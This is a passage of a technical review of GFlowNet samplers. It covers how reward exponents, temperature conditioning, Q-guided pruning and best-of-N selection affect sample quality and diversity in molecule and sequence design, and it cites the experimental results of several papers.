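With the left doors worth 2, squaring the step probabilities lowers the average reward from 34.7 to 21.6, while squaring the rewards raises it to 96.2. With a very high exponent on the step probabilities, the sampler would always go left and get 2. By contrast, raising β on a perfectly trained sampler can never lower the average log reward.

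The reinforcement learning view explains the difference. When the left doors are each worth 1, going left has a value of log 100, which comes entirely from the entropy of choosing among 100 doors, since log 1 is zero. Going right also has a value of log 100, but all of it comes from reward. Raising β multiplies only the reward part, so going right becomes more valuable than going left. Sharpening the steps multiplies the whole value, including the expected entropy of later choices, so it also strengthens the preference for directions with many options.

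The effect of sharpening the steps therefore depends on how the designer divided the construction into steps. If all 101 doors opened off a single corridor, there would be only one choice, and squaring its probabilities would be the same as squaring the rewards. The effect also depends on the backward policy, P_B. In the toy example, two backward policies gave the same object probabilities, with AB at 50%. Squaring the step probabilities changes AB's share to 44% under the policy that split AB's flow evenly and to 69% under the one that sent all of it through A. Squaring the rewards gives 62% under either policy.

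Kim and colleagues ran into this limit when they designed a network that takes β as an input. Their method divides the network's raw scores for each action (its logits) by a learned function of β, which sharpens or flattens the action probabilities at every step. They note that this has limited expressive power if the scores themselves don't depend on β. In the door example, with left doors worth 2, the left door needs the higher score at β = 1 and the right door needs it at β = 2, but dividing both scores by a positive number can't reverse their order. Kim and colleagues suggest also feeding β into the rest of the network, so that the scores can change with it.

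### A continuum with reward maximizers

The equivalence puts proportional samplers and reward maximizers on a single scale, set by β. At each state, both kinds of policy choose actions according to the rewards reachable through each one, but they combine those rewards differently. In units of reward, the value of going left when the doors are worth 2 is 2 × 100^(1/β). This is 200 at β = 1, which is the sum of the rewards. It drops to 20 at β = 2 and to 3.2 at β = 10, and it approaches 2, the best single reward on that side, as β goes to infinity. The value of going right is 100 throughout. The policy changes smoothly with β, and the more likely direction switches from left to right at about β = 1.18.

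The same objective limits how far a perfectly trained sampler can fall short of a reward maximizer. At exponent β, the sampler maximizes E[log R] + H(p)/β, and its entropy can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of possible objects. Its average log reward is therefore at most (ln N)/β below that of the best object. For the smaller molecule task in *QGFN*, with about 10¹² possible objects and β = 32, this guarantees a typical reward (the geometric mean) of at least 42% of the maximum. For the larger task, with about 10¹⁰⁰ objects, the guarantee is less than a thousandth of the maximum. Guaranteeing 90% would take an exponent of about 260 on the first task and 2,200 on the second. These are worst cases, and a sampler can come close to the maximum at a much lower exponent if few objects have rewards just below it.

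The fact that a network at β = 1 solves a reinforcement learning problem doesn't show that it has goals, because almost any random process solves such a problem. If a distribution gives every outcome a positive probability p(x), it is the best policy for a final reward of log p(x) and an entropy coefficient of 1. A fair die, for example, is the best policy when the reward is constant. The equivalence shows only that someone could have obtained the sampler by training a policy on a reward. The same is true of the die, so this condition is too weak to identify an agent.

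The same policy can also be described without maximising anything. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) connects GFlowNets to estimating how much reward a policy would collect by acting at random. In the original doors example, random choices behind the left door would earn 1 on average, and multiplying by the 100 doors there gives a flow of 100. The right side has one door with an average of 100, so its flow is also 100. A network could learn to sample in proportion to these flows without searching for the best door.

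None of this shows that a proportional sampler lacks goals, either. If a policy trained by soft reinforcement learning counts as an agent, it is hard to exclude a GFlowNet with the same action probabilities just because its training loss is different. A stronger conclusion is that a perfectly trained GFlowNet at a high exponent acts almost exactly like a reward maximizer on the same construction task, so it can fail in the same ways even if we call it a sampler.

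The proofs also apply only under restrictive conditions. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open what happens when the network learns P_B during training, since the step rewards would then change as the policy learns. The environment must also be deterministic, as it is when adding a fragment to a molecule always gives the same result. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) finds that soft reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact inference when outcomes are deterministic, but only to variational inference, an approximation, when they are partly random. When the environment is random and objects can be built in several ways, Deleu and colleagues see no consensus on how to guarantee that a policy with the right target distribution exists. The proofs therefore don't cover a system that acts in the outside world, where the same action can have different results.

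## Training a sampler at high exponents

A perfectly trained GFlowNet samples objects in proportion to R(x)^β for any exponent β, but training gets harder as β rises. The values the network has to fit grow with β. The network also learns mostly from objects it builds itself, and it builds fewer kinds of object as it becomes more selective.

### The exponent in the loss

For a path that ends at object x, the trajectory balance loss with a reward exponent is

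(log Z + log P_F − β log R(x) − log P_B)²

where P_F and P_B stand for the products of the step probabilities along the path. Suppose an untrained network gives equal probability to two molecules, each with a single path, and one has twice the reward of the other. The best it can do by adjusting Z alone is to split the difference, which leaves a gap of 0.35 × β on each molecule. The loss is then 0.12 at β = 1, 12 at β = 10 and 123 at β = 32. At β = 5,000 it is about 3 million. The gradient, which determines the training updates, grows in proportion to β.

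Kim and colleagues and *QGFN* both train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Scaling up all gradients equally therefore does little harm, but a gradient much larger than recent ones can. Suppose the network has fitted the molecules in its training data so far and then samples one with 10% more reward than predicted. After the exponent is applied, the gap in log reward is about 0.1 at β = 1 and 3 at β = 32, so at β = 32 one molecule can dominate a batch and upset probabilities that were already right. *QGFN* reports that raising β often makes training less numerically stable, even though the loss uses logarithms.

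A high exponent also requires more relative precision. At any β, the network gets the odds between two molecules right to within a factor of 2 only if the difference between their log-probabilities is accurate to within 0.69. If the log rewards span 2 units, the network has to fit a range of 2 with that accuracy at β = 1 and a range of 64 at β = 32.

A high exponent can also make log Z hard to learn. Multiplying every reward by a constant c leaves the target unchanged but adds β log c to log Z, which the network has to learn. Kim and colleagues start log Z at 5 in their fixed-exponent networks, with a learning rate of 0.01, so under Adam it moves by roughly 0.01 per step. They list a reward normalization constant of 10 for three of their four main tasks. If that makes the top reward 10, log Z has to reach at least 230 at β = 100 and 11,500 at β = 5,000, but it can move by only about 10 in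 1,000 training steps. While Z is far too small, the loss pushes up the probability of every high-reward path in the batch, which reinforces whatever the network happened to sample first.

### How a sharp sampler stops exploring

Most training runs draw their paths from the network's current forward policy, usually with some random steps mixed in. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of 100 states to show how this can go wrong. At each state, the network either stops or moves to the next one. Stopping at the first or last state earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1. A correct sampler stops at the first state 34% of the time.

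An untrained policy that stops half the time at each state almost never reaches the far end. Training on the reward at the near end then makes the policy stop there more often, so it becomes even less likely to reach the far end. With ordinary trajectory balance, the network found the far end only after about 190,000 paths and had not converged after 200,000.

The experiment did not vary the exponent, but we can calculate its effect for a network that has learned every reward except the one at the far end. At β = 1, this network would reach the last low-reward state and stop there once in 199 paths. At β = 2 this would happen once in about 10,300 paths, and at β = 3 once in about a million. Raising β therefore makes the network much less likely to get near the reward it hasn't found.

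Random steps help less than one might expect. Suppose one step in ten is uniformly random, and half of those random steps end the path. A policy that has learned to stop at the first state would then get through the whole chain at most once in about 3,000 attempts. Malek and colleagues found that neither random steps nor a higher-temperature sampling policy solved the problem. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason. Once a policy has nearly collapsed onto a few regions, both the policy and a uniform random walk give the unvisited high-reward objects almost no probability, so a mixture of the two also gives them almost none.

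A second paper from the same group, *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026), explains why the network doesn't correct itself. The average loss is the sum of the losses on easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach objects, each weighted by those objects' share of the training paths. Training soon brings the easy-to-reach term close to zero. The hard-to-reach term also stays small because very few training paths reach those objects, so the network gets almost no signal that they are missing.

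The paper also proves that a network can have zero loss on every path it samples and still miss most of the target. Such a network reproduces the reward exactly on the objects it can reach and implicitly assigns zero reward to the rest. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a sharp sampler has found all the best objects.

### Diversity collapse in experiments

*QGFN* tested a range of exponents β on building molecules from fragments. For each β, the researchers trained networks with five random seeds and drew 1,000 molecules after training. They counted modes, meaning molecules with a reward above 0.97 and a similarity to one another below 0.65 on a standard chemical scale. Average reward rose with β, but past some point the samples became much less diverse. The paper attributes this to the network collapsing around high-reward points and being unable to explore further.

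As β increased, the average similarity between molecules first fell and then rose. Moderate sharpening therefore did not reduce diversity by that measure on this task, and an early trial at a modest exponent would not have revealed the collapse.

Even a perfect sampler produces less diverse samples when the target is sharper, so this experiment can't show how much of the collapse comes from the target and how much from poor training. Researchers can separate the two effects on grid problems, where they can calculate the target exactly. The reward's peaks lie near the corners of the grid and are equally high, so a correct sampler visits all of them at any exponent.

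Malek and colleagues ran ordinary trajectory balance on six two-dimensional grids, with 32 to 144 cells per side and very low rewards between the corners. They report the average error per cell after 10,000 sampled paths, which sums to about 1.5 over all the cells of each grid. A sampler that reproduces one of four equal peaks and misses the other three would score exactly 1.5, so each network had apparently found a single corner. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 cells per side, the sum is 1.87, which matches finding one peak out of 16.

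These networks collapsed even though their exponent had not been deliberately set high. The low reward between the peaks caused the collapse. Raising β lowers that reward further relative to the peaks, so it worsens a problem that GFlowNets already have.

The target doesn't depend on where the training paths come from, so researchers can add paths from another source. Malek and colleagues train a second GFlowNet whose reward is the original reward plus a multiple of the main network's loss, so it goes more often to places the main network has learned badly. On the same six grids, this cut the summed error to between 0.05 and 0.14. *Avoid What You Know* also uses a second network, which samples from R(x)^β but only among objects that the main network undersamples. This helped the main network find high-scoring bit strings faster even in a test with a very sharp target, where a perfect string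 is up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the worst one.

*Boosted GFlowNets* trains several networks in sequence, each on the reward that its predecessors failed to capture. In a peptide design task, a single network trained without exploration noise found an average of 33 distinct high-scoring antimicrobial peptides. With a noise level of 0.1, it averaged about 70,000, with a standard deviation of about 105,000 over five runs. The best boosted version averaged about 114,000, with a standard deviation of 79,000. Because results vary this much between runs, one good run is weak evidence that the same settings will work well again.

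The peptide experiment also capped the reward. Every peptide with a predicted activity of at least 94% got the same reward, so that the network would not oversample the few with the highest predictions. Under such a cap, no exponent can make a correctly trained sampler generate one capped peptide more often than another.

### The achieved exponent

Because training is imperfect, the β in a paper's table of settings may not describe what the network does. Taking logarithms of the target distribution gives

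log p(x) = β log R(x) − log Z_β

so for a perfect sampler, a plot of log p(x) against log R(x) is a straight line with slope β. For an imperfect one, the slope of the best-fitting line is the achieved exponent.

Measuring the slope requires the probability of producing a given object x, summed over all the ways to build it. *GFlowState* (2026), a paper on visualizing GFlowNet training, describes the usual estimate. Starting from x, one samples several paths back to the empty object using the backward policy and averages the ratio P_F/P_B over them. For molecule AB in the toy example, the path through A has P_F = 1/4 and P_B = 1/2, so the ratio is 1/2, which is AB's probability. The paper recommends a test set that covers the full range of rewards. A line fitted only to the best objects could miss that the network oversamples poor ones.

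The only published slope regularly cited in this literature comes from the first GFlowNet paper. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) reports that a fully trained network on a small-molecule task had a slope of 0.58 when log sampling probability was plotted against log reward, where a correct sampler would have a slope of 1. The network sampled molecules roughly in proportion to the reward to the power 0.58, so it produced low-reward molecules too often. The 2023 paper considers this kind of underfitting a central practical difficulty in training GFlowNets.

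Suppose the same shortfall held at high exponents. In the example with a dozen molecules at reward 1 and a million at 0.9, a perfect sampler at β = 150 draws one of the dozen 98.9% of the time. A network that reached only 58% of that exponent would sample at β = 87 and draw one of the dozen about 10% of the time.

Common measures of fit cannot detect this shortfall. Many papers report the rank correlation between a network's log-probabilities and the rewards on a test set. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* notes that this correlation can be perfect even when the slope is wrong, since any positive slope puts the objects in the same order. Linear correlation cannot detect a wrong positive slope either. *GFlowState* (2026) still describes the correlation between log-probability and log reward as a typical summary, but says only that a high value indicates the network "may"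 sample proportionally.

The 2023 paper instead uses problems small enough to list every object, and compares the rewards of the network's samples with those of a correct sampler's. This reveals underfitting, but a network that has found only one of several equally good regions would still pass.

Checking a network's internal estimate of the reward doesn't replace checking its samples either. Some GFlowNets learn the flow through each state, and multiplying that flow by the probability of stopping there gives an implied reward. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found that when networks were trained on paths from outside their own policy, the implied reward could be reasonably accurate even though the sampling probabilities were not.

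A shortfall in the achieved exponent can hide risk. If a network trained at β = 32 behaves as if β were 19, its samples may look safe at a nominal setting of 32. Better training would then make the sampler sharper without any change to the nominal β. This is an inference from the definition, but exploration methods like those of Malek and colleagues aim to improve fit in this way.

### One network for many exponents

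A GFlowNet trained with a fixed reward exponent β has to be retrained whenever β changes. A temperature-conditional GFlowNet takes β as an input instead. Training is easier at low exponents, and what the model learns there may carry over to high ones.

Kim and colleagues trace temperature conditioning to two earlier applications. Zhang and colleagues used a variable temperature in scheduling problems to control how smooth the objective is, and Zhou and colleagues used one to infer evolutionary trees. Kim and colleagues consider both sets of results promising but see little evidence in them of what the temperature input itself contributed. Jain and colleagues built a related network for problems with several objectives, which takes the user's preferences among those objectives as input.

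Training draws a new β for each update from a chosen range and minimizes

(log Z(β) + log P_F(β) − β log R(x) − log P_B(β))²

Every learned quantity now depends on β, including Z. In the toy example, Z is 8 at β = 1, 26 at β = 2 and 92 at β = 3. Kim and colleagues use a small separate network to predict log Z from β.

Kim and colleagues compare two ways of feeding β into the policy. The conventional one, which they call Layer-GFN, turns β into a list of numbers and joins it to the network's representation of the partial object. The network then has to learn how β should affect each step. They found this harder to train than a separate network for each exponent. A more elaborate encoding of β usually made the loss steadier, but it increased the number of modes found on one task and reduced it on two others.

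The paper's own design, Logit-GFN, divides every action's score by a learned function f(β), as in the door example. As expected, f(β) shrank towards zero as β rose, so the network put more probability on the highest-scoring actions. The design builds in this general tendency to sharpen, and the network has to learn only how fast to do it.

Because this division can't change which action is more likely, Kim and colleagues also tested a combined version that feeds β into the score network.

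*Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) examines a special case in which this limit is harmless. If the network picks each part of an object independently of the others, rescaling the scores never changes how finished objects rank by probability. The ranking should stay the same, because R(x)^β ranks objects in the same order at every positive β.

The paper then points out that temperature cannot change how the sampler ranks candidates. In its example, one candidate scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 on three criteria, and another scores 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The first has the higher weighted average, 0.72 to 0.60, despite nearly failing the third criterion, but a more cautious rule would choose the second. No temperature setting can make the sampler prefer the second, because temperature changes only how strongly it prefers the higher-scoring candidate. A low β spreads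 the samples out but still favours the first. The paper instead gives the network separate inputs for caution.

*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) adds another adjustable setting, the relative weight of the forward and backward policies during training. Weighting them unequally gives up the exact balance that guarantees samples in proportion to the reward, so β alone no longer specifies the training objective.

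### Fit inside and outside the trained range

Kim and colleagues measured the fit directly on a three-dimensional grid with 32 cells per side. They trained the conditional networks on exponents from 1 to 3, tested them up to 5, and trained a dedicated network at each exponent for comparison. The table gives the error summed over all 32,768 cells, assuming the published figures are averages per cell. A perfect sampler would score 0, and one with no overlap with the target would score 2.

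| Network | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 1.21 | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Layer-GFN | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.80 |
| Logit-GFN | 1.29 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Combined | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The high errors at β = 1 may partly reflect the difficulty of estimating many small probabilities from limited samples, so the comparison within each column is more informative. The dedicated networks failed from β = 3 upward. Their error of 1.76 is close to the 1.75 that a sampler would score if it found only one of eight equal corners. The combined network, which trained on several exponents, did far better on the same targets, so the dedicated networks' collapse was a failure of training.

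Inside the trained range, Layer-GFN fitted the target slightly better than Logit-GFN because Logit-GFN is less flexible. Outside that range, Logit-GFN fitted better. By β = 5, Layer-GFN was as bad as a dedicated network, while Logit-GFN had become only a little worse. Results on a four-dimensional grid were similar, except that the dedicated networks still worked at β = 3 and failed at β = 4.

In the stability test, Kim and colleagues trained conditional networks on β from 10 to 50 and measured the loss on samples drawn at β = 5,000. They did this on two tasks, the design of short DNA and RNA sequences. A network trained only at β = 5,000 was extremely unstable. Layer-GFN was better but still erratic, and Logit-GFN's loss stayed low and steady. This is good evidence that Logit-GFN avoids numerical trouble, but weaker evidence that it sampled correctly, because the loss covers only the paths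 the network sampled, and at β = 5,000 those may all lead to a few objects.

The exponents in these experiments are also higher than the β that the network receives, because each task multiplies β by its own reward exponent. That reward exponent is 3 for the DNA task and 8 for the RNA task, so a β of 50 means a total exponent of 150 for DNA and 400 for RNA.

In another experiment, the networks trained on data without high-reward objects. The DNA training set contained 32,898 of the 65,536 possible sequences, all from the lower half of the reward range. The small-molecule data also came from the lower half, and the RNA data were 5,000 random sequences. After 1,000 training steps, the networks generated 2,048 samples at each of several values of β, far above and below the trained range. At high β, Logit-GFN produced samples that scored better than its training data.

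Layer-GFN also often produced good samples, but it tended to do so regardless of β, so lowering β would not reliably have widened the spread. Dedicated networks got worse at high exponents, which Kim and colleagues take as a reason to prefer conditional ones. Part of the gap may come from a dedicated network's log Z, which would still be far from its correct value after 1,000 steps at high exponents.

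### Using the exponent to search

The main practical claim for Logit-GFN is that varying β during training finds more good objects. Kim and colleagues tested this on four biochemical tasks, with much lower exponents than in the stability test.

| Task | Range of β | Exponent after the task's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules (QM9) | 1 to 3 | 5 to 15 |
| Protein-binding molecules (sEH) | 1 to 5 | 6 to 30 |
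| DNA sequences (TFBind8) | 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 |
| RNA sequences | 2 to 3 | 16 to 24 |

In each round, the network built 32 objects at exponents drawn from the range and then trained on a buffer of past objects. Over 2,000 rounds (5,000 for RNA), Logit-GFN found more modes than Layer-GFN, a dedicated GFlowNet, three reinforcement learning methods and a method that randomly modifies molecules. The paper plots the counts as curves over three random seeds. On the small-molecule and DNA tasks, Logit-GFN also beat dedicated networks at every fixed exponent tried.

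The comparison was not quite even, because on three of the tasks Logit-GFN made four or five training updates per round while the dedicated networks made one. When Kim and colleagues gave the dedicated networks more updates, Logit-GFN still found more modes.

The order of the exponents during training also mattered. On the small-molecule task, raising β gradually found more modes than drawing it uniformly throughout. Starting with a high β and lowering it made fast progress at first, then slowed sharply. This fits the chain example, where a network that is selective early on stops visiting regions it still needs to learn about. Starting with a low β lets the network sample more of the space before it concentrates on the best parts.

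### Requests beyond the trained range

A conditional network accepts any value of β, including values far beyond those it was trained on. Kim and colleagues treat this as an advantage, and their results show that it can work. But it also lets a user request sharper behaviour than anyone has trained or tested, without changing the network's weights.

*QGFN* reports poor results from a Logit-GFN trained on the fragment task with β from 1 to 64 and sampled at β = 78. The researchers chose that value to keep the similarity between molecules near their limit of 0.65, since greedier settings made diversity collapse. The average reward was 0.717 and the average similarity 0.689. An ordinary network trained at a fixed β of 32, less than half of 78, produced better and more varied molecules, with an average reward of 0.780 and a similarity of 0.545. A single achieved exponent can't describe the Logit-GFN,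 because it favors high rewards too weakly and samples from too narrow a set of objects.

The structure of Logit-GFN suggests how such a request could go wrong. Suppose the first construction step decides whether the network builds one of the million molecules with reward 0.9 or one of the dozen with reward 1. Below β = 107.5, the correct policy usually chooses the million, so a network trained only on exponents from 10 to 50 learns a higher score for that choice. At β = 5,000 the correct policy would always choose the dozen, but dividing the scores by a tiny number makes the network choose the million even more reliably. Its samples would be consistent, but every one would have a reward of 0.9. If β also feeds into the scores, the network could in principle learn how the balance between the groups shifts with β and extrapolate, though nothing in its training would check the result.

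A request for an extreme exponent may therefore turn a conditional network into a strong optimizer, as the experiment with the low-scoring DNA data suggests, or make it concentrate its samples on mediocre objects. Tests at the trained exponents can't show which will happen, so a developer would have to sample at the values users can enter and check both the rewards and the variety of the samples.

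## Making a trained sampler greedier without changing the exponent

The reward exponent β sets the target that a GFlowNet trains toward. A user who wants higher-scoring objects can also override some of the network's choices while it builds an object, or draw many objects and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Both methods work on a trained network without changing β.

### A second network that estimates the reward ahead

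*QGFN* trains a second network alongside the GFlowNet to estimate an action value, Q(s, s′), which is the average reward the sampler would collect if it moved from partial object s to s′ and then kept building. In the paper's example with two doors, the flow is 100 through each door, but Q is 1 for the left and 100 for the right, because flow is the sum of the rewards behind a door, while Q is their average.

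The reward arrives only when an object is finished, which can take 27 steps on the paper's main molecule task. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, usually corrects each estimate using the network's own estimate one step later, but that worked badly here. Results began to improve when the correction used an estimate from at least five steps later, and the researchers settled on 25 for this task. With that many steps, Q mostly reflects the average reward the current sampler gets rather than the reward ideal choices would bring. The average is easier to learn and still good enough to guide the sampler toward better actions.

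### How Q and the forward policy combine

A parameter p between 0 and 1 sets how much influence Q has, and the user can change p after training. At p = 0 the sampler follows the forward policy P_F alone. *QGFN* proposes three rules for combining P_F and Q when p is above 0. In the formulas, μ is the combined policy and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

The p-greedy rule takes the action with the highest Q with probability p, and otherwise samples from P_F:

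μ(s′|s) = (1 − p) × P_F(s′|s) + p × 1{s′ has the highest Q}

The p-quantile rule discards roughly the fraction p of actions with the lowest Q, and samples from the rest in proportion to P_F. Here q_p(s) is the cut-off value of Q at state s:

μ(s′|s) ∝ P_F(s′|s) × 1{Q(s, s′) ≥ q_p(s)}

The p-of-max rule discards every action whose Q is less than p times the highest Q available:

μ(s′|s) ∝ P_F(s′|s) × 1{Q(s, s′) ≥ p × max Q(s, ·)}

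In the two-door example, p-greedy with p = 0.4 goes right with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, which raises the average reward from 50.5 to 70.3. The p-of-max rule always goes right once p exceeds 0.01. If the left doors are worth 2 each, sharpening the step probabilities makes the sampler favor the left, which is the worse side. Q is then 2 on the left and 100 on the right, so it still ranks the right side higher.

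Even a moderate p can have a large effect because the rule applies at every step. Over a path of 20 steps, p-greedy with p = 0.4 overrides the forward policy eight times on average. It samples every step from P_F in only about one path in 27,000.

But raising p to 1 doesn't necessarily lead to the argmax limit. Suppose one first step leads to a million molecules with reward 0.9 and a dozen with reward 1, while another leads to ten molecules with reward 0.95. If Q is the expected reward under a proportional sampler, it is about 0.90 for the first step and 0.95 for the second. A sampler that always follows the highest Q takes the second step and never finds a molecule with reward 1. Raising p favors actions with a high average reward, so it differs from raising β, which shifts probability toward the objects with the highest reward.

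### Results on the fragment task

In its main comparison, *QGFN* trained each method to build molecules from fragments and then sampled 1,000 molecules, with five random seeds. The reward is predicted binding strength. Similarity is averaged over pairs of sampled molecules, so a lower value means more variety.

| Method | Average reward | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, β = 32 | 0.780 | 0.545 |
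| Logit-GFN, sampled at β = 78 | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| p-greedy | 0.950 | 0.551 |
| p-quantile | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| p-of-max | 0.969 | 0.514 |

The comparison gives the Q-based rules a slight advantage because the researchers chose p after training, using plots of reward and similarity at many settings. For p-of-max, they raised it from 0.91 in training to 0.9858. The trajectory balance network had no such setting to adjust. Still, the 0.19 increase in average reward is much larger than the differences between seeds, which were about 0.003 for both methods.

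Training with Q also changes which molecules the GFlowNet learns from, so the table combines that effect with the effect of using Q during sampling. A further experiment separates them by attaching an already trained Q to GFlowNets that had trained without one. Under p-of-max, the trajectory balance network's average reward rose from 0.780 to 0.953, while its similarity stayed at 0.545. For a network trained with a related loss, subtrajectory balance, average reward rose from 0.716 to 0.939 and similarity rose slightly, from 0.513 to 0.536. Both GFlowNets kept their original weights and the exponent of 32 used in training. Anyone with a suitable Q and access to a sampler's action probabilities could do the same.

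### Why the samples stayed varied

Raising β far enough on this task made the samples much less diverse, but raising p didn't. The pruning rules keep P_F's proportions among the remaining actions, and P_F still spreads samples over regions according to how much reward they hold. Most of the discarded actions were also bad. The network chooses among 100 to 1,000 actions and can't undo a poor match between two fragments.

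The researchers checked this by making the sampler take actions that p-of-max would have discarded, and the rewards dropped sharply. P_F had assigned those actions an average probability of 3.5%, about 13 times the probability under a uniform choice among the roughly 382 available actions. Q was therefore correcting errors or compromises in the forward policy, not just removing actions it would almost never have taken.

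Pruning hurts when most actions are useful. p-quantile did poorly on the RNA tasks, where the network has only five actions (four nucleotides and stop). It also did poorly on bit strings built one bit at a time, but no longer lagged when the network could add any of 16 four-bit blocks.

Average similarity can also miss a collapse. A sampler that produced only 20 molecules, equally often and with a similarity of 0.49 to one another, would have an average similarity of about 0.516, almost the same as p-of-max. *QGFN* also counts separate high-reward modes among the samples, and that count rules out such a severe collapse here.

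The paper acknowledges that the method depends on how well Q is learned, and that its experiments didn't test how performance changes with model size or compute. Training took 6 hours 20 minutes with p-greedy, compared with 3 hours 25 minutes for trajectory balance, but sampling was no slower. When the researchers sampled at a different p from the one used in training, Q ranked actions much less accurately. However, it mostly remained a lower bound on the reward that followed, so the actions it kept usually led to at least the predicted reward.

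### Searching before each step

Tree search can supply the same kind of guidance. In *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulate continuations before each construction step and record the average reward that follows each action. They turn these averages into a distribution, give it weight α in a mixture with P_F, and use the mixture to collect training paths. They say that finding good molecules early can matter more than matching the target distribution.

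On a molecule task, Zhu and colleagues' method visited 5,204 molecules before its best 100 averaged a score above 8, compared with 10,800 for QGFN and 12,816 for trajectory balance. On a grid problem where they could check the fit, it matched the target less closely than an ordinary GFlowNet. More greediness didn't always help. After 40,000 training steps, the method had found 105 molecules that scored above 8 with α = 0, 459 with α = 0.2, and 101 with α = 0.6. They attribute the drop at high α to the search settling too early on regions that only looked promising. These counts include every distinct molecule, however similar, so they are a poor measure of diversity.

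A designer can also use search to follow the stated target more closely. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) reports that a tree search from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning improves both training and sampling. A system that plans ahead is therefore not necessarily greedier than its exponent implies.

### Keeping the best of N samples

The simplest method is to draw N finished objects, score them and keep the best one. This requires neither a second network nor access to P_F. In the example with a dozen molecules at reward 1 and a million at 0.9, the chance of keeping a top molecule is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance that a single draw gives one.

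| β of the sampler | Average draws per top molecule | Draws for a 50% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 52,000 |
| 32 | 2,900 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 430 | 300 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2 |

These figures assume a perfectly trained sampler. Raising β from 1 to 50 barely changes the average reward of the samples, but it reduces the number of draws needed for selection from 75,000 to 430, a factor of about 174. The trajectory balance network in *QGFN* generated 1,000 molecules in 2 minutes 44 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, 430 draws would take just over a minute and 75,000 less than three and a half hours, plus the time to score them. Scoring is usually fast if a learned model does it, but if each score requires a laboratory test, 75,000 draws are not feasible.

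Guiding a sampler as it builds an object can take much less computation than generating several objects and keeping the best. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches for flow-matching policies, a different kind of generator from GFlowNets. Steering each sample with the gradient of Q beat keeping the best of 4 samples. Keeping the best of 16 did slightly better than steering, but selection needed orders of magnitude more computation.

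Many GFlowNet papers already report results only for the best samples. Zhu and colleagues, for example, report averages over the best 100 molecules, which depend on both the sampler and the selection step. Two samplers with the same β can score very differently on such a measure if they draw different numbers of samples.

### Reweighting finished samples

Selection returns a single draw. To get a sharper distribution instead, a user can weight each draw x from a proportional sampler by R(x)^(β−1) and resample the draws in proportion to their weights. With enough draws, the resampled set follows a distribution proportional to R(x)^β. If the sampler's exponent is β₀ rather than 1, the weight is R(x)^(β−β₀).

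This is importance sampling, which *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025) describes as simple in concept but often high in variance. In the molecule example, half the samples at β = 107.5 should be top molecules, so each top molecule drawn from the β = 1 sampler gets about 75,000 times the weight of a mediocre one. A batch of 1,000 draws has only a 1.3% chance of containing a top molecule. If it does, that molecule gets about 99% of the weight, and the resampled batch is almost entirely copies of it. Otherwise, all the weights are equal and resampling doesn't improve the batch.

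The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic used in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), would not detect the second problem. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it ranges from 1, when one draw has all the weight, to the number of draws, when the weights are equal. A batch with no top molecules would have the maximum value of 1,000, even though half of the target is missing.

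Reweighting by R(x)^(β−1) also does not remove the sampler's errors. If a sampler was trained for an exponent of 1 but reached 0.58, these weights give an exponent of β − 0.42 instead of β. Weighting each path by R(x)^β × P_B/P_F, using the network's actual step probabilities, corrects this. When trajectory balance holds exactly, this weight equals R(x)^(β−1) times a constant.

Choi and colleagues point out that, at the training exponent, the trajectory balance loss squares the log of the path's weight, up to sign and the log Z term. Reducing the loss therefore makes the weights more even. *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026) proves a version of this for tables of zeros and ones with fixed row and column totals. It draws tables with a GFlowNet and uses the weights to estimate how many such tables exist.

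Choi and colleagues also weight unfinished objects, copying promising ones and dropping poor ones during construction, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. They use it to find training data that the sampler would miss, and they keep the target's stated exponent. The same procedure could be used with a sharper target than the network's own, because the user supplies the reward used in the weights.

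### Greediness during training

Training methods can favor high-reward objects without changing the target distribution. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* proposed reward-prioritized replay because trained networks were producing too many low-reward objects. Each training round adds a batch of previously seen objects, with a fixed share drawn from those with the highest rewards. The backward policy P_B samples paths to these objects, and the network trains on those paths with the usual loss.

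Local search goes further by improving objects before training on them. *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) takes a finished object, removes its last few steps with the backward policy and rebuilds it with the forward policy. By default, the search continues from the new version only if its reward is higher. Every version goes into the training data, and half of each training batch comes from the top tenth by reward. The exponents stay at 3 to 8, depending on the task.

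With the same number of reward evaluations, local search increased the number of modes found on a protein-binding task from 706 to 5,228. On one RNA task with β = 8, trajectory balance alone reached 33% of the average reward that a correct sampler would get, and local search raised this to 87%. Both networks had the same stated exponent, and neither used local search during testing. The improvement came from fitting the target better, so it probably reflects a higher achieved exponent. But the measure is capped at 100%, so it can't show whether the network overshot its target on the tasks where local search scored 100%.

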